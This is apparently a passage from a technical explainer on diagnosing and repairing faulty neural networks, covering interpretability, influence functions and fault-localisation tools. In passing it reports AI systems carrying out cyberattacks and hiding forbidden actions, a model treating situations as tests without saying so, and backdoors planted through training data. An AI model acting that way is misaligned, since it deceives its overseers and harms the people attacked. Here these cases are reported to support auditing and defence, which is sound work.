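The second version swaps the units. The third multiplies the weight going into the light's unit by 6 and divides the weight coming out by 6. The two changes cancel because relu(6b) equals 6·relu(b). All three versions give the same y for every input. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes reordering as perhaps the most studied redundancy of this kind. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders.

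The 3 in the original formula therefore has no fixed meaning on its own. Only the product of the weights along the path from the light to the output does, and that product is 3 in every version. As a result, a repair method that minimises the distance between old and new weights could choose different repairs for two networks that behave identically. For example, reducing the light's contribution from 3 to 2 takes a change of 1 in the first version but only 1/6 in the third, where 0.5 becomes 1/3.

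These symmetries do little to prevent an engineer from reading a network, though. The engineer usually has one network with one set of weights, and its units stay in the same order throughout the study. For comparing networks, Han and colleagues describe algorithms that match the units of two separately trained networks well enough to merge them.

Ambiguity about circuits is a bigger problem. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), researchers can find several different circuits for the same behaviour of a language model, depending on how they analyse it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that one discovery method gave markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined the behaviour. Two engineers could therefore blame different parts of a network for the same failure, and would have to change each part to see whether the failure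 disappeared.

### Neurons with several meanings

A circuit is only readable if its parts mean something to a person. Early work on image classifiers cast doubt on whether they do. The most famous example, Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, was a neuron that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several concepts in the same neurons.

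Three concepts can share two neurons, for instance, if the neurons can output negative numbers. Each concept corresponds to a pair of outputs, drawn as an arrow of length 1 on a plane, with the three arrows 120 degrees apart. To detect a concept, the next layer multiplies the current outputs by that concept's pair and adds the two products. The sum is 1 if that concept is present and −0.5 if one of the others is, and a ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0. Detection is perfect when only one concept occurs at a time, but if two occur together, each registers as 0.5. Neither neuron represents a single concept, so researchers began training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

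Several researchers challenged this picture in late 2026. Cammarata attributes much of the original evidence to weak tools and to flaws in one early image classifier, InceptionV1. With later improvements in architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given only a written description of a neuron, another language model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. Some neurons still had mixed roles.

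Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a mixture. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that responds to two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Judged by their effect on the output, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests a compromise in which superposition occurs in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, but not in the neurons, where the interference would be too harmful.

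The case against reading individual neurons has weakened considerably since 2025, but their number still makes whole networks hard to read. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's specialised blocks with only a 2.9% rise in loss. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, even though most of those neurons have some connection to the fact.

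### Networks trained to be readable

Some of this bulk comes from how developers train networks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be 0, which left each neuron with few connections. They then removed as much of each model as they could while keeping it able to do a particular simple task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same loss.

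One task was to close quoted text with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one early neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. An engineer could read this circuit almost as easily as the braking policy.

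These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Setting a larger share of the weights to 0 makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had not found a way to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The circuits also explain only selected tasks, not everything a model does. The method shows that networks are hard to read partly because of how they are trained, but it is not yet a practical way to build a model as capable as those in use.

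### Reading only what a repair needs

Repairing a network may not require reading all of it. An engineer can diagnose the braking policy's needless stops just by noticing that the light adds 3 to y while the constant subtracts only 2. Reading part of a large network can also narrow the search for a fault, but it doesn't show whether the unread parts are sound.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activations in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped auditors find cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not guarantee that the descriptions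 are true, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model (one trained further for a particular purpose) with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the fine-tuning had introduced. Because the method examines the differences between the two networks, most of what they share can stay unexplained.

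For years, the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team was to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and the need for practical tools had grown. AI systems, including Claude, had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what was driving those decisions. Newer models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading it reveals less.

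Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025). That two leading teams changed course suggests that full explanation is too slow for present needs, but not that it is impossible. Cammarata was arguing for greater optimism only weeks before Lindsey's announcement. According to Anthropic, techniques that put a model's inner workings into plain language make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

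### What the weights do not record

Even if a network could be written out in full, the result would not show which training examples produced its rules. Suppose training chooses a single weight w to minimize the total squared error between w·x and the targets. One dataset has two examples, both with x = 1 and with targets of 2 and 4, so the best w is 3. Another dataset has one example, with x = 2 and a target of 6, and the best w is again 3. If the target of 4 was a labelling mistake and should have been 2, correcting it and retraining changes the first model's weight to 2. The second model also had a weight of 3, but its dataset does not contain this mistake.

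A large network's final weights are its starting weights plus the sum of all the small changes made during training. Many sequences of changes can produce the same weights, or different weights with the same behaviour. The braking policy could have been learned from drivers who watched the light in front, or from a simulator in which cars were programmed to brake at every light. The repair would need recordings of other situations in the first case and a corrected simulator in the second.

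Better interpretability tools cannot recover information that the weights do not contain. Language models can sometimes make useful guesses about the training data from the weights, but reliably tracing a behavior to its source in training requires records. OpenAI could connect its models' mentions of goblins to the "Nerdy" personality because it still had the training datasets and could check how the reward had scored the answers in them.

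## Tracing a failure to the training data and correcting the data

If the training data is still available, an engineer can look for the examples that led to a wrong decision. The direct way is to remove one example, retrain the network and see whether the decision changes, but testing every example in a dataset of 50,000 images this way would take 50,000 training runs. Training data attribution instead estimates, without retraining, a score for each example's effect on a chosen output, such as the network's answer on one failing input.

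### The influence function

The best-known of these scores is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to measure how much a single observation affects a fitted model. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They calculate how the trained weights would change if one training point counted slightly more or less.

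Let θ be the weights that minimise the average loss R(θ) over n training points, and L(z, θ) the loss on point z. If z counts for a small amount ε more, training minimises R(θ) + ε·L(z, θ) instead, and the best weights move by some amount Δ. At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

∇R(θ + Δ) + ε·∇L(z, θ + Δ) = 0

For a small Δ, ∇R(θ + Δ) is roughly ∇R(θ) + HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. ∇R(θ) is zero because θ was already a minimum. The derivation also ignores the change in ∇L, which is small and has a small factor ε in front of it. This leaves

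Δ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

Each point contributes 1/n of the average loss, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. For an output f, such as the prediction on one input, the estimated change is then

change in f ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

In this formula, ∇L(z, θ) measures how the loss on the point z changes with the weights, H⁻¹ converts this gradient into a change in the weights, and ∇f(θ) converts that into a change in the output.

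A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is too large to store or invert. Koh and Liang instead compute the product of H⁻¹ and ∇f(θ) once, using an iterative method that never builds the full matrix, and then multiply the result by each training point's gradient.

### Four points and one wrong label

Suppose a program fits y = θx to the points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 0), where the last label should have been 4. The θ that minimizes squared error is Σxy/Σx² = 14/30, or about 0.467. With the correct label it would be 1.

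If the loss is ½(θx − y)², a point's gradient is (θx − y)·x, and H is Σx²/4 = 7.5. The gradient at (4, 0) is 1.867 · 4 = 7.467, so removing that point changes θ by an estimated 7.467/(4 · 7.5) = 0.249. The prediction at x = 1 equals θ, so it changes by the same amount.

| Point removed | Estimated change in θ | True change after refitting | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.018 | −0.018 | 1/30 |
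| (2, 2) | −0.071 | −0.082 | 4/30 |
| (3, 3) | −0.160 | −0.229 | 9/30 |
| (4, 0) | +0.249 | +0.533 | 16/30 |

The estimate ranks the mislabelled point first and gets the sign right, but it predicts less than half of the true rise. The shortfall comes from the term that the derivation ignored. The bad point supplies 16 of the total curvature, Σx² = 30, and this share, 16/30, is its leverage. Removing the point leaves the other three with a curvature of only 14, so the true rise is 7.467/14 = 0.533. In any linear fit of this kind, the true change is the estimate divided by 1 minus the leverage.

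Points far from the rest of the data have the most leverage, so the estimate is least accurate for some of the points an engineer most wants to examine. The problem shrinks as the dataset grows. In a linear fit, the leverages add up to the number of weights, so with few weights and thousands of points, most points have very little leverage.

Koh and Liang found that predicted changes in loss closely matched those from actual retraining for a linear classifier trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 weights, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. For the network, they removed a training point and continued training from the existing weights, which avoids much of the chance variation of a fresh run.

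They also used the scores to find labelling errors. They flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam, and scored each email by its influence on its own loss. A simulated reviewer who checked the emails in order of this score repaired the dataset sooner than one who started with the highest losses or checked at random.

### Why the estimate weakens for deep networks

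The derivation assumes that training ended at a single best set of weights. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that a deep network may have many equally good sets, and that training usually stops before reaching any of them.

Stopping training early can make the estimate badly wrong even for the four points. Suppose the program starts at θ = 0 and takes two steps, each time subtracting 0.01 times the total gradient, 30θ − 14. The first step gives θ = 0.14 and the second gives 0.238. At θ = 0, the model predicts 0 for x = 4, which matches the wrong label, so the bad point has no effect on the first step. On the second step it lowers θ by 0.01 · 16 · 0.14 = 0.0224, so training without it would give 0.2604. The influence function, applied at θ = 0.238, predicts that removing the point would raise θ by 0.127, more than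 five times the actual change, because the formula applies only once training has converged.

In deep networks, the Hessian often has directions with no curvature or negative curvature, where the formula breaks down. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the curvature in every direction, but the resulting score no longer estimates the effect of removing a point and retraining. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore treats the score as a measure of how far a trained language model's preferences shift when one sentence is given more weight.

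The formula also does not account for when the network was trained on an example. Most language models are trained on general text first and on examples of good answers later, but the influence function treats the data from both stages as one dataset.

### Differentiating through the training run

The two-step calculation gave the right answer because it followed the bad point through each update. The same approach works for a network. Let wᵢ be the importance of example i, which is 1 normally and 0 if the example is removed. With learning rate η, one training step is

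θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · Σ wᵢ∇L(zᵢ, θₜ)

where the sum covers the examples used in that step. Changing wᵢ alters this step directly and every later step indirectly, because the later steps start from different weights. A program can apply the chain rule backwards from the final output through every update, adding up the contributions of each wᵢ along the way. It needs no inverse Hessian and no assumption that training has finished.

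Memory used to limit efforts to trace the effect of training examples through the whole of training. According to Bae and colleagues, nobody had done this exactly for a network with more than about 300,000 weights. Their method, SOURCE, uses about six saved copies of the network. It divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods in nearly all of their tests, and did especially well on networks that had not finished training or had learned from two datasets in turn. All the methods were much less accurate when the researchers removed only one example.

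*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) made the exact calculation practical for much larger networks. It uses an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that recomputes intermediate steps from saved ones instead of storing them all. It also fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so the same dataset always produces the same network. The scores then apply to the particular network that failed, rather than to the average of many networks trained on the same data.

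To test the scores, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of training examples, retrained, and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. Their measure, the linear datamodeling score, is 1 if the predictions put the retrained networks in the right order and about 0 if they do no better than chance. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier, where existing methods reached about 0.25. It scored 0.97 on fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion weights, where existing methods did no better than chance. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more of the data, up to 20%, because the method extrapolates linearly from the original dataset.

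MAGIC has to go back through training for each output it explains, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation because one backward pass can trace any weighted sum of outputs. An engineer with 100 related failures could trace their total loss in a single pass. To score each output separately, the paper's two algorithms measure a few well-chosen sums and estimate the individual scores from them. Both beat comparable methods on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights.

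### How well attribution works on language models

MAGIC, the exact method, can still fail on a long training run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then applied MAGIC to the whole run of a model with 86 million weights. The derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% at each step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over 30,518 steps, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the derivative kept the scores finite, but they predicted the results of retraining poorly, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.22.

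Short stretches of training gave much better results. On a model with 152 million weights, Lee and colleagues scored four stretches of 100 steps, each starting from a saved copy. The median correlation with retraining was at least 0.86 in all four and at least 0.99 in three. Scoring a short stretch suits a failure that appeared between two saved copies of a network, but it cannot connect the failure to data from much earlier in training.

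When the researchers changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the ranking of individual blocks of text also changed, and was almost unrelated to the old one. Patterns across broad types of data did carry over between runs. For instance, worked arithmetic examples were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When the researchers removed all of these examples during a later phase of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed an equal amount of random data. An engineer who plans to retrain from new random weights therefore has better reason to correct a type of data than to delete the highest-scoring blocks.

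High-scoring examples may not contain what the engineer is looking for. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models, one on a full collection of text and the other on the same text with a particular fact or grammatical construction removed. They chose questions that only the first model got right, so the answers must have depended on the removed text. Three approximate influence methods found relevant examples on average, but many of those examples lacked the fact or construction itself. An example can score highly because it shares some other feature with the question. If a model names the wrong capital for Poland, a high-scoring sentence might mention Poland but not its capital.

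### Starting from the failures

Attribution traces a single output back to the training data. Other tools look for what many failures have in common and use this to select data for retraining. MODE, from 2018, compares a network's internal states on inputs it classifies correctly with those on inputs it misclassifies. It uses the differences, which point to the internal features behind the errors, to choose inputs for retraining. Suppose a digit classifier misreads some 5s as 6s, and neurons that respond to closed loops are more active on these than on other 5s. Retraining would then use more 5s whose lower curve nearly closes.

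*HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022) is a tool for showing engineers the likely causes of a network's failures before they retrain it. For each failing image, it computes a heatmap of how much every neuron in a layer contributed to the output. It then groups images with similar heatmaps, and an engineer looks at a few from each group. For one network that detects where a person is looking, 5,371 failing images fell into 16 groups, so an engineer inspecting five images per group would look at only 80.

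The groups can also show that more data would be the wrong repair. In networks for gaze and head position, HUDD found some causes that additional images help with, including eyes looking almost midway between two directions and a lack of training images of faces turned left with the eyes looking right. Another group contained closed eyes, for which the gaze network had no category, so the engineer would have to add one. A further group came from a simulator that had generated unlikely face positions.

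For causes that retraining can fix, the engineer collects new, unlabelled images. HUDD selects those whose heatmaps resemble one of the groups, and a person labels only those. The tool duplicates images from the smaller groups until all groups are the same size, then retrains the network on these images and the original data. Keeping the original data helps preserve accuracy on inputs the network already handled. Across six networks, HUDD improved accuracy more than retraining on the same number of images chosen by simpler methods, with a gain of up to 30.24 percentage points.

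On a task of detecting eyeglasses, MODE raised accuracy from 83% to 89%, removing about a third of the errors, and HUDD raised it from 84% to 97%, removing about four-fifths. Fahmy and colleagues trained on the same images as MODE's developers but used a different network architecture, which may have had more room to improve. They had no working version of MODE to run on their own network, so it is unclear how much of HUDD's larger gain came from the tool and how much from the architecture.

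### Relabelling, removing or adding

The four-point fit shows how the possible corrections differ.

| Correction | New θ |
|---|---|
| Add one correct point, (4, 4) | 0.652 |
| Add ten copies of (4, 4) | 0.916 |
| Remove (4, 0) | 1 |
| Relabel (4, 0) as (4, 4) | 1 |

Adding correct data reduces the effect of the wrong label but never eliminates it. Removing or relabelling the mislabelled example restores the right slope, but only relabelling keeps information about x = 4. Relabelling is therefore better unless the input does not belong in the dataset, as with a corrupted image, or nobody can establish the right answer. In those cases, removal is better.

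In this example, the influence function predicts the effect of relabelling exactly. Koh and Liang estimate this effect by subtracting the gradient with the new label from the gradient with the old one. This gives (7.467 + 8.533)/30 = 0.533, which is the true rise. Relabelling keeps the point in the training set, so its contribution to the curvature stays too, and the error from leverage disappears.

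A correct label can also get a high score. Suppose the 0 at x = 4 is a correct measurement of a machine that shuts down above 3.5. Its score would be the same, but removing the point would leave a model that predicts 4 where the right answer is 0. The engineer would instead need more measurements near 3.5 and a model that can represent a sudden drop to 0. Somebody therefore has to check each suspicious example before changing it.

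For language models, rewriting training answers can work much better than removing them. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make four models more willing to admit that a question has no reliable answer. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, changed them, and retrained each model. Deleting the supposedly harmful examples or doubling the weight of the helpful ones had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing the selected answers with an admission of uncertainty consistently made the models decline more unanswerable questions, and had a much larger effect than rewriting randomly chosen examples. The influence scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, even though they did not reliably predict the effect of deletion.

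Removing examples has worked better when the dataset itself taught the fault. Fine-tuning a language model on bad advice in one area can make it behave badly in others, which is called emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), filtering such data by influence changed the rate of misaligned answers more effectively than filtering by a rubric that scored how wrong and assertive the advice was. The most influential examples differed from model to model, and the researchers could not identify what made them influential. *Concept Influence* (2026) found that plain influence functions were worse at filtering than methods that use a direction in the model's activations representing the unwanted trait, such as flattery. Luo's results may differ because deleting a few examples from a general collection of answers leaves many others that teach the same habit.

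A model can fail because its training data lacks certain examples, even when every label is correct. Koh and Liang created such a case with records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, from which a model predicted who would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 3 of the 24 children in the data had returned. They removed 20 who had not, leaving 3 returns among 4 children, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients gave little hint of the cause, since 14 other features had larger ones than the feature marking a patient as a child. When they traced one of the errors, each of the four children had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. The right correction is to restore the 20 missing children, because relabelling the remaining four would falsify their records and removing them would leave the model with no children to learn from.

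If the missing cases do not exist yet, attribution can help people decide which to collect. *GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that learn from human demonstrations. A model that handles images and text proposes practice tasks related to the one the robot will face, and people demonstrate a few of each. GUILD uses MAGIC to score each demonstration by its effect on the loss over a small set of recordings of the target task. It averages the scores for each practice task, and people then record more demonstrations of the task with the highest average. GUILD has to recompute the scores after each batch because another demonstration of a task becomes less valuable as examples of that task accumulate.

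On real robots, policies trained this way performed about 25% better on average than those trained on an even spread of the proposed tasks. In a separate comparison limited to existing recordings, training on GUILD's selection also worked better than training on all of them. GUILD's choices outperformed those of experienced roboticists on average, though only two roboticists took part in the real-world comparison.

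Giving existing data more weight takes less work than collecting more, but it addresses a different problem. *Repairing Group-Level Errors for DNNs Using Weighted Regularization* (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2022) describes an image classifier that confused cats and dogs 8.1% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the next most confused pair. The training set had the same number of images for every class, so a shortage of cat or dog images was not the cause. Giving the two classes more weight during retraining can help the classifier separate them, but it may also shift their boundaries with other animals and introduce new errors there.

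### How retraining can teach a new shortcut

Retraining on the failing examples may replace one wrong rule with another. In every failure of the braking policy, the light is either off when the policy should brake or on when it should not. A network retrained on these failures alone could therefore reach zero error by braking whenever the light is off.

Training on the original data along with the failures prevents the policy from simply learning to do the opposite of what the light indicates. Suppose the original data has 1,000 states in which the light always indicates the right action, and the engineer adds 1,000 failures in which it always indicates the wrong one. Following the light is now right only half the time, and so is doing the opposite, but a rule based on speed and distance fits all 2,000 states.

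But another rule may fit the recordings equally well. Suppose the original recordings come from dry roads and all the new ones from a test track in the rain. The network can then learn to follow the light in dry weather and do the opposite in the rain. It would make no errors on the training data or on further recordings from the wet track, but it would still have the original fault on dry roads.

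In Koh and Liang's experiment, an unrepresentative sample of four children was enough to teach a model a wrong rule about that group. HUDD duplicates images, which could carry a similar risk. If one group has only five images, all of the same person, the network may learn to recognise the person instead of the head position. Scoring data by its effect on the loss does not remove the risk if the recordings used for scoring contain the same misleading pattern.

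To guard against this, the engineer can collect the exceptions in the same conditions as the original data. For the braking policy, the engineer would record both kinds of failure on dry roads as well as wet ones, so that the right action can't be predicted from the light, the weather, or the two together. To collect such data, the engineer has to know which features might mislead the network. Retraining on the data also still changes every weight, which is one reason to consider editing only the weights behind the failure.

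## Finding and adjusting the weights behind a failure

Of the 36 repair methods that You et al. collected, 14 modify selected neurons and leave most of the network unchanged. These methods typically rank weights or neurons by how much they contribute to the failure, which is called fault localisation, and then search for better values for the few ranked highest. Ranking narrows the search, since even a simple network has thousands of weights, too many to search over at once.

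### Scoring weights with Arachne

*Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) applied this pattern to classifiers. The tool needs only some inputs the network gets wrong and some it gets right. The first version was limited to the weights leading into the output layer, while the later version described here scores weights in every layer.

Each weight gets two scores. The first is the size of the loss gradient, which shows how much a small change to the weight would change the error. The second, the forward impact, measures how much the weight contributes to the network's output. For a weight wᵢⱼ that connects neuron i to neuron j in the next layer, it is

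forward impact = (oᵢ·wᵢⱼ / Σₗ oₗ·wₗⱼ) · ∂O/∂oⱼ

where oᵢ and oⱼ are the outputs of the two neurons and O is the output of the whole network. The fraction is the weight's share of everything that arrives at neuron j, and the derivative is the effect of neuron j on the final output. A weight with a large gradient but little forward impact may need a drastic change to alter the decision, which could upset other inputs.

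Arachne computes both scores on the failing inputs and again on an equal number of passing inputs, then combines them:

score = (score on failing inputs) / (1 + score on passing inputs)

Arachne scores each weight on how much it affects the failures and how little it affects the correct answers. It keeps every weight that no other weight beats on both scores. In tests on three small image classifiers, this left between 8 and 14 weights on average.

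The second step uses differential evolution, a search method that compares candidates and needs no gradients. This suits repair because the number of correct answers changes in jumps. The search starts with 100 candidates, each a full set of new values for the selected weights. For each candidate, it picks three others, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and computes

v = x₁ + F·(x₂ − x₃)

where F is a random number between 0.5 and 1. A rival takes about 70% of its values from v and the rest from the candidate, and replaces the candidate if its fitness is at least as high. The fitness is

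fitness = Σ s(passing inputs) + α · Σ s(failing inputs)

Here s is 1 for a correctly classified input and 1/(1 + loss) for any other, so a candidate that comes closer to the right answer scores higher even if it is still wrong. The default α of 10 makes one failing input count as much as ten passing ones. The search ends after 100 rounds, or sooner if the best candidate has not changed for ten rounds.

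To test the ranking, Sohn and colleagues added random noise to one weight until the results changed for at least 0.1% of the test images. In a clothing classifier, Arachne ranked the altered weight above 99.5% of the others on average, compared with 92.4% when using the gradient alone. But that network has about 79,400 weights, so on average about 400 still ranked higher.

The forward impact helped more in the repairs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, repairing a random tenth of the errors left about 14 fewer correct answers out of 10,000 when the researchers chose the weights by both forward impact and gradient, and about 103 fewer when they used the gradient alone. Changing randomly chosen weights had almost no effect.

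Arachne did much better when repairing a single kind of error, cats mistaken for dogs. It corrected 83% of these errors in the images used for the repair and 71% in new images. But while accuracy on cats rose by 40 percentage points, accuracy on dogs fell by 37. The repair had largely moved the boundary between the two classes, so the network now mistook dogs for cats. Lowering α to 1 prevented most of this damage but also removed most of the improvement.

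### How the failing inputs determine the suspects

The braking policy shows what gradient localisation can miss. Its formula is

y = a·relu(v − d) + c·relu(b) + k

with a = 1, c = 3 and k = −2. The gradient of y with respect to a is relu(v − d), the gradient with respect to c is relu(b), and the gradient with respect to k is always 1.

| Failing input | Distance weight a | Brake-light weight c | Constant k |
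|---|---|---|---|
| Missed braking (v = 3, d = 2, b = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Needless braking (v = 2, d = 2, b = 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an engineer gives the method only the case where the car failed to brake. The light is off in that case, so changing c has no effect on y, and the method doesn't select c, the weight that produces the shortcut. The search might then raise a to 2.5, which makes the policy correct whenever the light is off, but the car still brakes at any distance when the light is on.

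The needless braking reveals a fault in c. Lowering c to 2 corrects the output for this input and makes the policy correct whenever the light is on, but the car still fails to brake for the input in the first row.

Supplying both failures leads to a full repair. Arachne uses the gradient of the loss, which takes into account the direction of each error. The missed braking requires a higher y and the needless braking a lower one, so the two gradients for k have opposite signs. With a loss that treats the two errors alike, they cancel, and k drops out of the ranking. This is the right result because no value of k alone would fix both failures, since the first requires a value above −1 and the second a value of −3 or less. Setting the remaining candidates, a and c, to 2.5 and 2 meets the specification at every speed and distance, with the light on or off.

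The failing inputs chosen determine what localisation finds. Mixing many kinds of failure can also weaken a repair. Arachne corrected only 9 to 13% of randomly chosen errors, and Sohn and colleagues suspect that it was trying to fix too many types at once. DISTRREP, which You and colleagues also studied, localises each type of misclassification separately, then merges the resulting changes, giving priority to the riskiest mistakes.

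### Interventions, earlier checkpoints and limited retraining

CARE, a tool from Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, ranks neurons by intervening on them. It fixes a neuron's output at some value β, runs many inputs through the network, and averages a measure U of the unwanted behaviour:

effect of neuron x = E[U | do(x = β)]

The "do" means that the program sets the neuron's value, regardless of what the neuron would have computed. At the missed-braking input, setting the output of the light's ReLU to 1 raises y from −1 to 2. CARE can therefore detect the light's influence even when the light is off. But while b is 0, changing c cannot correct that input, so a neuron can have a large causal effect even when changing its outgoing weight doesn't help with the repair.

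CARE selects the top 10% of neurons and adjusts their weights by particle swarm optimisation. This method starts with a group of candidate sets of weights and moves each towards the best values it has found and the best that any candidate has found. In one test, a network with 139 neurons predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and its rate of favourable predictions differed by 1.3 percentage points between men and women. Adjusting 13 neurons reduced the gap to 0.7 points but also lowered accuracy from 88% to 86%. *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025) describes a later tool, CCBR, which looks for faulty neurons by examining how the network's behaviour would change if those neurons behaved differently.

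NeuRecover looks for the fault in the network's training history. Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022), in *NeuRecover*, reasoned that an error should be easier to fix if the network once got that input right. The tool compares the final network with a copy saved earlier, which in their tests was one pass through the training data before the end. It sorts inputs into those that the network has since lost (right before, wrong now) and those it has gained (wrong before, right now). The suspects are

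(G_lost ∩ F_lost ∩ D) \ (G_gained ∩ F_gained)

where G and F are the sets of weights with the largest gradients and forward impacts on those inputs, and D is the set of weights that changed most. In words, the tool selects weights that changed a lot and affect the lost inputs, except those that also affect the gained ones. Suppose the braking policy's c had been 2 at the earlier checkpoint and had since risen to 3. The needless braking would be a lost input, and c would be a suspect as long as no gained input depended on it.

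Tokui and colleagues used NeuRecover on three networks that misclassified cats as dogs. It corrected between 5% and 12% of these errors and made at most about 2% of previously correct answers wrong. Arachne's first version corrected more of the errors but also made more of the correct answers wrong.

Tests of NeuRecover suggest that the fitness function can matter more for preserving correct answers than the weights the search starts from. Without the rule that uses training history to protect weights behind the gained inputs, the tool broke more correct answers in seven of nine tests, but usually less than twice as many. Tokui and colleagues had also changed Arachne's fitness function to measure the share of inputs corrected and preserved instead of their number. When they restored the original function, the tool broke more correct answers in eight of the nine tests, and at least three times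 as many in six of these.

I-REPAIR uses ordinary training for the second step, adjusting the weights. As You and colleagues describe it, the tool is for engineers who have only a few samples and no access to the training set. It uses gradients to find weights that affect the failures more than the correct answers, then updates only those weights by backpropagation. For the needless braking, this could mean freezing a and k and lowering c in steps of 0.5. After two steps c is 2 and y is 0, so the car no longer brakes there. Gradient updates need far fewer trial runs than a search, but they are guided by the loss rather than by a direct count of the inputs the change fixes or breaks.

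### Comparing a faulty network with a clean one

SHARPEN, the tool in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, ranks neurons by their estimated Shapley values. Shapley values come from game theory and divide a team's result among its players. A player's share is the average change in the result when that player joins, taken over every order in which the team could assemble. Calculating exact values is impractical for a large network, so SHARPEN uses Deep SHAP, which estimates them in a single backward pass by comparing a neuron's activations with its activations on reference inputs.

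The main test case is a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants through the training data. Whenever a trigger appears in an image, such as a small square in one corner, the network gives the attacker's chosen answer. SHARPEN runs an image with the trigger through the faulty network and through a clean copy, and scores each neuron j as

C(j) = |S_faulty(j) − S_clean(j)|

where S is the neuron's estimated Shapley value. It averages these differences over each layer to find the most suspicious layers, then takes the highest-scoring neurons within them.

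A search method called CMA-ES then adjusts their weights. It draws a batch of random changes, ranks them, and shifts later draws towards the better ones. It also learns which weights are best changed together. The ranking penalises the unwanted behaviour, lost accuracy, abnormal activations and large changes to the weights.

To test whether the localisation mattered, the researchers repeated the search on randomly chosen neurons and on the lowest-ranked ones. The table shows how much each repair reduced the fault.

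| Fault | Top-ranked neurons | Random neurons | Lowest-ranked neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in an image classifier | 99.12% | 0.51% | 0.05% |
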